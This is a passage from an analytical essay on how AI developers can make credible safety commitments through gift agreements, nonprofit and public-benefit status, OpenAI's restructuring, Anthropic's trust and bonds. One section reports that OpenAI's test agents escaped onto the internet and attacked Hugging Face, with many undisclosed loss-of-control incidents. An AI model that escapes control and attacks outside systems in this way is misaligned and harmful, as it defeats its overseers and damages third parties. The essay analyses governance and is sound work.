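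DeepMind had therefore got further than Musk, because it had a signed document and a named body. But the public has never seen the agreement or a list of the board's members. The agreement was also structurally weak, because Google owned DeepMind after the sale and so controlled both sides of the contract. DeepMind could hardly sue its own parent, and no outsider is known to have had the right to sue.

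The founders then spent years seeking more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring without agreeing. It merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, and in 2025 it dropped its wider pledge not to build AI for weapons.

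The timing probably mattered more than the wording. In 2013 the founders could refuse to sell, so Google had a reason to offer them something. After the sale, their main threat was to resign. Google was also paying for expensive research with no certain return, which gave it an understandable reason to keep control of the results.

### What to put in writing

The clearest remedy for a donor to a nonprofit AI laboratory is a signed gift agreement. The agreement should state that the money is for research under the nonprofit's control, describe the events that would break that condition, and say that later e-mails cannot change its terms. If the donor uses a donor-advised fund, the laboratory should sign the conditions too, because the fund's paperwork will normally describe the gift as unconditional.

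Vague conditions such as "remain true to the mission" would leave a court with the same dispute as in Musk's case. A better trigger is an event with a date, such as the laboratory's transfer of more than 10% of its staff or intellectual property to a company with private investors. OpenAI's transfer of nearly all its intellectual property would clearly have met that condition. A clear trigger also has a drawback for the donor, who would have little excuse for suing late.

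The agreement can reduce that danger by creating a recurring duty, such as requiring the laboratory to certify each January that no transfer has taken place. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the California Supreme Court held that each breach of a recurring obligation can start its own limitations period. A false certificate in 2027 could therefore support a claim even if the donor had missed an earlier one, though perhaps only for the later harm. If the two sides want to negotiate after a dispute arises, they can sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the limitations period during the talks.

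The agreement should also name an enforcer who can still act if the donor dies, loses interest or starts a rival company. A second charity is a good candidate if it would receive the money after a breach, as another medical school would have received the professorship in the Los Angeles case. It would have a financial reason to watch the laboratory, and a court would be less likely to see its claim as a competitor's. The donor should give the charity a right to inspect records, because outsiders might otherwise not learn of a transfer until years later.

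Having to hand over $40 million would not deter a laboratory whose technology has become worth billions. The donor would do better to require the second charity's consent before any transfer. A court could enforce that requirement by blocking the deal. But the second charity might refuse a change that the laboratory needs. OpenAI's founders, for example, had some reason to think donations alone would not keep them competitive with Google. The agreement could therefore allow a transfer without the charity's consent if an independent arbitrator finds that the laboratory cannot pursue its purpose without new capital and that the nonprofit will keep control of safety decisions.

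## Nonprofit and public-benefit status as a commitment

Musk's case rested mostly on e-mails, but OpenAI's founders had also written a promise into a legal document. In 2015 they set up OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with a charitable purpose. This purpose limits what directors may do with the organisation's money, and it stays in force after they leave. How well it protects the public depends on whether it changes the motives of the people in charge and on who can enforce it.

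### Giving up profit to earn trust

A nonprofit can make a profit but cannot pay it out to the people who control it. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the law professor Henry Hansmann argued that this rule helps customers who cannot judge what they are paying for. Someone who pays a relief agency to feed people abroad never sees the meals, so the owner of a for-profit agency could deliver half of them and keep the money saved. A nonprofit's managers have less reason to do that because they may not keep the savings.

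Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer built a model of this idea in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). An entrepreneur agrees a price first and chooses the quality afterwards, and no contract can fix the quality. Let c(q) be the cost of quality q, and let b be what one more unit of quality is worth to the entrepreneur personally, perhaps as a matter of conscience. An owner who keeps every dollar of profit chooses q so that

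c′(q) = b.

The head of a nonprofit can enjoy profit only indirectly, for example through a better office or shorter hours. If a dollar of profit is worth only d dollars to this person, where d is less than 1, the condition becomes

d × c′(q) = b.

Suppose quality q costs q²/2 to produce, and whoever runs the firm personally values each unit of quality at 2. An owner who keeps the profits chooses a quality of 2, while a nonprofit head, who values each dollar of profit at only 50 cents, chooses 4. Buyers foresee the higher quality and pay more, so even a self-interested entrepreneur may do better by founding a nonprofit.

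Nonprofit status protects quality only if the person in charge already has some reason to care about it. Without one, the head of a nonprofit would cut quality as far as the owner of a for-profit firm would.

Research on nursing homes, where residents often cannot judge or complain about their care, broadly fits the theory. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies. Forty clearly favoured nonprofit homes, three favoured for-profit ones, and the rest were mixed. The two kinds of home may attract different managers and residents, which could explain part of the gap.

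The theory fits AI safety less well, because customers have little reason to pay extra for protection that mostly benefits other people. A nonprofit AI developer gets its reward from donors and idealistic recruits instead. Their support matters most in its early years, before it needs billions of dollars from investors.

### What a cap on profit does

A developer can try to get some of the benefit of nonprofit status by capping what investors may receive and giving any profit above the cap to charity. Suppose a company earns 10 if it tests its models carefully and 16 if it skips the tests. Its managers act for the investors but also value careful testing at 3.

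| Cap on investors' profit | Investors get if the company tests | Investors get if it skips the tests | Gain from skipping | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| 14 | 10 | 14 | 4 | No |
| No cap | 10 | 16 | 6 | No |

The cap stops protecting the tests once it rises above 13, and above 16 it makes no difference at all.

A high cap on investors' returns can still discourage gambles. Suppose a careful strategy earns 10 for certain, while a reckless one has a one-in-five chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing. Without a cap, the gamble is worth 20 on average. With a cap of 40, it is worth 8, so investors prefer the careful strategy. This may be the more important effect in a race for a technology that could make its owners very rich.

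### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation has no limit on profit. Under Delaware law, its certificate of incorporation must name at least one public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, but the statute does not rank the three.

Directors therefore keep wide discretion. They meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that delayed a risky model for three months would almost certainly pass this test, and so would many boards that released it. Public-benefit status would have helped the founders of craigslist put users ahead of profit, as they wanted to, but it rarely forces directors to do so.

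Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. If OpenAI lists its shares, a charity could gain the right to sue by buying $2 million of them, although it would still have to show that the directors' decision was indefensible.

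Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the company's promise to benefit them. Delaware's statute expressly provides that directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit.

A company can also drop its public-benefit status. Delaware used to require the votes of two-thirds of the shares, but since 2020 board approval and a simple majority of the shares have been enough, unless the company's certificate requires more. Elon Musk's company xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up the status by May 2024. Few people noticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

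### OpenAI's three structures

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary managed by its nonprofit and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. A cap that high did little to discourage ordinary corner-cutting, though it made an all-or-nothing gamble less attractive. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI would let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

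In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had already opened a review, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to reconsider. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed a revised restructuring on 28 October. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

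| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |
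| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

Under the new structure, the nonprofit Foundation owns ordinary shares and a warrant instead of receiving profit above a cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

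The Foundation therefore gains from growth much as other investors do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, so a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.4 billion. Its directors are not allowed to take the Foundation's money for themselves, so Glaeser and Shleifer's mechanism still applies to them to some extent. But Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public needs caution.

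Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's description of its mission in a tax filing released in November 2025 left out the word "safely", which every earlier filing had included. The omission attracted criticism, but a nonprofit's certificate of incorporation sets its legal purpose, not its tax filings. OpenAI told California that the restructuring would leave the mission in the certificate unchanged.

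### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's Charter names nobody who can sue on humanity's behalf, but charity law partly makes up for this. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings set conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a contract with OpenAI on similar terms, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

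Under these terms, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. While the Foundation holds 26% of the votes, they would need about 90% of the remaining votes. That percentage would fall if the Foundation's stake shrank.

On safety and security issues, the directors must consider only the mission, rather than balance it against other interests as they usually must. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

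The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model and met no resistance, Not For Private Gain reports. When the restructuring was completed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that view. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed or for how long, so the delays may have done the company little harm.

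The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material weakening of its own special shares. The 21 days start only when the notice includes all the material facts. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the change. The Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, though no minimum period applies.

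Bonta or a successor can take disputes over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy. OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent, which makes it much harder to abandon than a policy on a website. But the two sides can agree to end it without a judge's approval or a public hearing, whereas changing a charitable trust usually requires a court's approval.

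The agreement also lets the Foundation's directors end its control of the company's board by giving up the special shares, known as Class N, on which that control depends. They would have to justify that decision under their duty to the mission, and an attorney general could challenge it.

The terms may even have preserved OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to success. OpenAI left this promise out of its April 2026 principles, but it agreed with both states that the company would use the principles in its Charter, which includes the promise. In September, the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained it. An attorney general could argue that the commitment still stands, although its wording is vague and the company's certificate does not contain it.

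### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's power over the company is a weaker check if the same people run both. After the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this was to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, but training does not remove the conflict of interest, because as Foundation directors they may have to dismiss themselves from the company's board.

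OpenAI had promised that within a year it would appoint a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the Foundation's board and the company's board. Both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain sees as a possible conflict of interest. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide whether an outside relationship could compromise a director's judgement.

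On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Christiano is unlikely to be a compliant board member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining. The government will lose some of his help, because he also advises the federal body that tests AI models and will now stay out of its model evaluations.

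*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a report by critics, points out that Christiano and Kolter still hold only two of the Foundation's 11 seats. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, they would need the votes of at least four directors who also sit on the company's board to remove anyone from it. Christiano's appointment probably matters more on the safety committee, where knowledge of the technology can change which questions people ask before a release.

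### How much is a public enforcer worth?

An attorney general has several advantages over the plaintiffs who have tried to enforce informal promises. An attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on a promise, as the Youngstown steelworkers had to. Bonta can also demand evidence before filing a lawsuit, and he does not own a competing company, as Musk does.

That power proved useful in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for two and a half days. Bonta's office opened an investigation and served a subpoena on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed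 only 27.

California sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, so the state can evidently staff a large case. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no charitable parent. It shows that the attorney general is willing to confront OpenAI, but not how well the restructuring terms would hold up in court.

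The state also acted only after a very visible failure. The terms entitle Bonta's office to meet the company's senior staff every quarter and a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year, but neither side has published what they discuss. Routine supervision takes staff, and charity regulators have few. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris et al., 2016) counted about 355 full-time posts across the American state offices that oversee charities, and almost a third of the offices had less than one full-time post. OpenAI's agreement with California helps a little by requiring the Foundation to pay for outside experts, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice. The agreement does not fund monitoring of training runs or safety tests.

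An attorney general may also have reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. The agreement says the company contributes more than a billion dollars a year to California's economy, and its first term is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor with other priorities could agree to weaker terms. Members of the public could object but not sue. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 organisations, could therefore only urge Bonta to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from the Musk trial.

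The most important term is also the hardest to enforce, because an attorney general would need evidence of directors' motives to prove that they considered shareholders' finances in a safety decision. Directors who approve a risky release can say that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and some may believe it. A breach would be much easier to prove if the safety committee had ordered a halt and the company had released the model anyway. The agreement therefore protects the public most when the committee is willing to use its power and knows enough to do so.

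The committee's members are part-time, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. But the agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

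## Entrenched provisions: trusts, special shares and supermajorities

The OpenAI Foundation owes much of its power over OpenAI to charity law, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and two attorneys general could insist on terms. A company that was never a charity has to build such protection into its own constitution. It can use entrenched provisions, which are harder to change than its ordinary rules. Anthropic has used several to empower a mission guardian, a person or body that investors do not choose and whose job is to protect the company's purpose.

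### Four tools

An ordinary Delaware company can amend its certificate of incorporation only with the approval of its board and of shareholders who hold a majority of the votes. Four tools make amendments harder or put some decisions beyond the majority's control.

A company can create a class of shares that elects some of its directors, and that class can be a single share with no right to profits. A veto share, often called a golden share, lets its holder block certain actions without running the company. In 2025, for example, the American government took a golden share in U.S. Steel, the company that had closed the Youngstown mills. The share lets the president block some plant closures.

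A supermajority rule raises the vote needed for a change. If the rule requires 75%, holders of just over 25% can block it. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead of particular people. It can hold a special share indefinitely, so the share does not pass to a founder's heirs or creditors.

| Tool | Who must agree to undo it | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Share class that elects directors | The board, a majority of shareholders and the holders of that class | A merger that cancels the class |
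| Veto share | The board, a majority of shareholders and the holder of the share | An action that is missing from the list |
| Supermajority rule | The board and the same supermajority | New votes for a friendly shareholder |
| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust agreement names | Trustees who share the managers' views |

Delaware courts read special rights narrowly, so their exact wording matters. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred shareholders kept their vote on a merger that would have cancelled their shares, because the certificate of incorporation expressly mentioned mergers. In an earlier case, preferred shareholders had no such vote because the certificate lacked those words.

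All four tools entrench decision-makers rather than any particular safety pledge. Anthropic already had its trust when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and it could do so without weakening the trust.

A company could entrench a pledge directly. Its certificate could forbid the release of any model until a named laboratory had finished a named test, and require a guardian's consent to change the rule. But tests go out of date quickly, as Anthropic found with its own. The main reason to entrench a guardian instead is that a guardian can respond to dangers nobody foresaw.

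### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to address the risks it creates for people who have no contract with the company. Customers and suppliers can negotiate terms that reflect their costs, but the public cannot charge Anthropic for those risks. Public-benefit status alone did not solve this problem, because directors still answer only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created a shareholder with a duty to consider the public as well as investors.

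The trust owns the only Class T share, which carries no right to profits and never expires. It could at first choose one of five directors and can now choose four of seven. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the trust had filled three of its four seats by early October 2026. Those directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan.

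The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but with one seat empty, the directors it had chosen held only three of the six occupied seats. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or in setting strategy. Apart from a few powers under the safety policy, the trustees can stop a dangerous release only by persuading the directors or replacing them. If they replaced the directors, the new ones would then have to overrule the managers. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

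The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty in late October.

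None of the four trustees comes from AI safety research, although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who does come from the field, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. That may suit trustees who mainly choose directors, but trustees who cannot judge technical evidence themselves have to rely on someone else's account of it, often the company's.

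The company also has some checks on the trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee. They can request any information that is reasonably relevant to the trust's purpose, but the company may withhold it to protect customers' confidentiality or to avoid clearly unreasonable effort.

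The company can also enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers mention no similar right for the public. So if the trustees neglected their duty to humanity, it would be up to the company and those shareholders to enforce the agreement, and they might well not object to the neglect.

### Who can end the trust now?

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers:

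1. The trustees and the shareholders agree.
2. The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trust gains the right to elect a board majority.
3. A supermajority of shareholders acts without the trustees.

Anthropic calls the shareholders' power to act alone a "failsafe", while *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls it a "kill switch". The supermajority needed to use it rises as the trust gains power, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave a percentage in 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders could not tell whether the trust had any real power while such terms were undisclosed.

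Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that the full details were still not public. In October, loops found no shareholder override in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public either.

Anthropic's stock market listing then changed who has the votes. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Issuing new shares does not dilute that percentage. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' control.

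The founders' share also elects every director the trust does not choose. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for investors to fill, but public shareholders now are not guaranteed one.

Whether investors can still end the trust depends on whether the founders' 50.1% counts in that vote. The percentages in the first column below are only illustrations.

| Supermajority required | If the founders' share counts: support the founders need among the other votes | If it does not count: support needed among the other votes |
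|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 85% | 70% | 85% |

If the founders' share counts, the other shareholders can never end the trust alone, because they have only 49.9% of the votes between them. If it does not count, they can, though perhaps not easily. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, so under an 85% rule they would need little help from other shareholders to block the change.

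Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees receive a special class of shares that votes only on certain matters. He does not give a percentage in that summary. If he is right, a power that Anthropic's designers meant to protect investors has passed to the founders and their staff. The trust would then be safer from outside investors but more exposed to the people it is supposed to oversee.

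The founders' control can also lapse. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. A 90% vote of the public shares would then become a 90% vote overall. If the same rule applies to a vote on ending the trust, a disagreement among the founders could return that decision to investors.

The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, so a new majority shareholder could not replace all the elected directors at once. The plan also covers the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission obtains the trust's share. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but those leave them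 wide discretion.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

In 2000 Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. Under the merger terms, Ben & Jerry's had its own board, controlled by independent directors who chose their successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever controlled operations and finance.

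The two sides settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered the sales inconsistent with the social mission. Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the directors and Unilever fought each other in court.

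In 2022, before the licence had run out, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream businesses into a separate company so that later decisions by the Ben & Jerry's directors could not hurt Unilever.

Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble", because the guardians harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The evidence for the harm to investors is less clear than they suggest. They point out that Unilever lost billions in market value and that its chief executive resigned. But Unilever had also angered investors in January 2022 with a failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. (Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

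The case that the directors damaged their own cause is stronger. Before the dispute, the Israeli company needed Ben & Jerry's consent each time it renewed its licence. Afterwards it needed no consent, so the directors had lost a power they could have used later.

The merger terms were an incomplete contract. A licensing decision concerns both the social mission and the company's operations, so each side could plausibly claim the right to make it. Unilever prevailed because it could deal with the licensee directly. An AI company's guardian would be in a similar position to the side that lost if it could declare a model unsafe but managers still controlled the computers running it.

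But the directors may have had considerable influence during the twenty quiet years. Unilever had a reason to avoid decisions that would provoke them, and outsiders would not have seen any bargains that resulted. The public collapse is therefore incomplete evidence of what the arrangement achieved.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was returning and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that people still dispute exactly what happened, although an independent review found a breakdown in trust.

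Defeating OpenAI's board did not require changing the company's governing documents. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). A superior who knows less than a subordinate will often approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing while uninformed could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without the formal right to decide.

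In a simplified version of their model, let E be the probability that a board finds out for itself which decision is best for the mission. Let α be the share of cases in which managers want the same decision as the board. If the managers always know the facts, and the board follows their advice whenever it does not, the board gets the decision it would have wanted with probability

E + (1 − E)α.

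Suppose the board can find out the facts for itself one time in ten and otherwise follows the managers. On routine matters, where managers agree with it 90% of the time, it makes the right decision 91% of the time. On whether to delay a profitable model, managers might agree with it only 20% of the time, and it would then make the right decision 28% of the time. If it could find out the facts half the time, that would rise to 60%. A guardian's right to information may therefore matter as much as its right to vote.

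In the model, close supervision weakens managers' incentive to investigate questions themselves. If b is what managers gain when the board follows their advice, their reward for investigating is only (1 − E)b, which shrinks as the board finds out more. A guardian can more easily justify weakening that incentive for a few dangerous decisions than for everyday business.

The board's complaint about Altman's candour fits this account, because directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them have little real authority. By dismissing him, they used the formal authority they still had. But in Aghion and Tirole's basic model, people carry out a superior's decision once it is made, and at OpenAI they refused.

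According to Fried and Reiter, 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. If they had left, the board would have kept legal control of a company of about 70 people. Hart and Moore's work on ownership explains this part better: control of an asset is worth little if the people who make it valuable can leave together and work elsewhere.

The employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. They also had reason to object because the board had explained so little that even people who shared its concerns could not easily tell whether the dismissal helped with safety. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter demanding that the board resign.

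Fried and Reiter regard this as a second case of double trouble. Investors nearly lost everything, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later founded competing companies. OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result. This is plausible, though the researchers left months later and may have had other reasons.

A smaller decision than dismissing the chief executive might have survived. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that it has since delayed two models without resistance, and staff are much less likely to resign over a short delay than over the loss of a popular chief executive. Anthropic's design is weak in this respect because the trustees' main power is to replace directors, which is closer to a dismissal than to a delay.

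### Will guardians do too little or too much?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that guardians will do too little. It describes employees with shares as "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the social mission, and concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. Other scholars whom Fried and Reiter cite expect similar pressure from investors, technology partners and founders, all of whom can withhold something the company needs.

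The reversal at OpenAI supports this prediction. Anthropic's willingness to lose its Pentagon contract counts against a simple version of it. But Anthropic's managers could take that stand without pressure from the trust, so it is weak evidence about whether a guardian could force them to. If Anthropic's employees can now help the founders overrule the trust, a group that is likely to favour profit, according to the chapter, has also gained a formal vote.

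Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little but worry more about them doing too much. Investors cannot remove them, and benefiting humanity is too open-ended a goal to measure and reward with a bonus. Fried and Reiter therefore favour an override like Anthropic's, which would discourage guardians from making reckless decisions and let investors dismiss them if they made such decisions anyway.

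Their evidence comes from very few companies. They know of only three that have both guardians who can override investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit. In two of those, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors could not override the guardians, and both companies had a crisis. Other companies with powerful guardians have avoided a crisis, but their missions conflict less with investors' interests. The foundations that control Hershey and Novo Nordisk, for example, have missions that mostly agree with what investors want, and mission-controlled companies such as Patagonia have no outside investors.

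An investor override also has a flaw that more evidence would not remove. Investors will be most eager to use it when a guardian's decision costs them a lot of money, whether or not the decision was right. Suppose a guardian blocks one model for a foolish reason, costing investors $1 billion, and another because it is dangerous, costing them $50 billion. Investors would probably dismiss the guardian only over the second decision, even though it was the right one.

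Fried and Reiter concede that an override weakens a guardian's ability to protect society. They do not claim to know whether the public would be better off if OpenAI's guardians were easier to remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would achieve much, because other companies would take up the profitable projects the guardians rejected. A court or independent panel that could remove guardians for neglecting the mission might deal with reckless guardians without letting investors make the final decision.

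The designers of Anthropic's trust made it easy to change at first and harder to change later, as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. They thought people rarely get such a structure right at the first attempt, but they also wanted to prevent anyone from dismantling it when the stakes were high.

An example with invented numbers shows why that can make sense. Suppose a new trust has a 40% chance of being badly designed, and being stuck with a bad one does 5 units of harm. A good trust prevents 2 units of harm, but investors who can easily abolish the trust will do so whether it is good or bad. Locking the trust in has an expected harm of 0.4 × 5 = 2, while leaving it easy to abolish has an expected harm of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so flexibility is better. Some years later, the chance of a bad design has fallen to 10% and the harm that a good trust prevents has risen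 to 20. The expected harm is now 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if the trust is locked in and 0.9 × 20 = 18 if it is easy to abolish, so locking it in is better.

The timing also helps with time inconsistency, because the company accepts the stricter rule before the temptation to break it is strongest. But a rising threshold protects the trust only if the voters stay roughly the same. Anthropic may have changed who can reach the threshold by giving the founders a share with 50.1% of general votes. Requiring the trustees' consent for any new class of voting shares would close that gap, as long as the trustees were willing to refuse.

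## Outside guarantees: bonds, contracts with third parties and independent review

Anthropic's trust can protect the company's mission only if the trustees are willing to resist the founders. The trustees and founders both act under rules that Anthropic wrote. A developer can also give power to outsiders by letting them hold its money, enforce a contract against it or inspect its evidence.

The economist Oliver Williamson set out the theory in *Credible Commitments* (1983), comparing business guarantees to the hostages rulers once gave each other to secure peace. A supplier may refuse to buy specialised machinery for a single customer because the machinery would be nearly worthless if the customer cancelled the order. If the customer puts up an asset that it would lose by cancelling, the supplier can safely buy the machinery and charge a lower price.

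Giving a hostage is also risky because the holder may invent a pretext for keeping it. Williamson remarked that a king who loves two daughters equally should therefore send the less beautiful one, whom her captors have less reason to keep. The best hostage is valuable to the party making the promise and worth little to anyone else. Money is a poor hostage by this standard, since whoever receives it values it as much as the developer that loses it.

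### Who holds, judges and claims

A bond is money or another asset that the promisor loses if an agreed judge finds a breach. Outsiders hold the bond, bring claims of breach and judge those claims.

A bank can hold the bond money, and a technical evaluator can judge whether the developer broke its pledge, as long as the evaluator earns the same fee whatever it decides. The claimant could be a charity that would receive the money after a breach, because it would then have a reason to watch the developer closely. The charity should not also be the judge, because it would have a reason to find breaches where there were none.

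The claimant, like the third party in Schelling's house sale, must also be hard to buy off. If a charity would drop an $8 billion claim for $1 billion, the developer is risking only $1 billion. The agreement could therefore require the judge's consent to any settlement.

### How large the bond must be

Without a bond, a developer keeps a costly pledge only if its gain from breaking the pledge, G, is no larger than the value of the trust it would lose, V. Now add a bond B, and let p be the chance that someone finds the breach and the developer loses the bond. The developer keeps the pledge if

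G ≤ V + pB.

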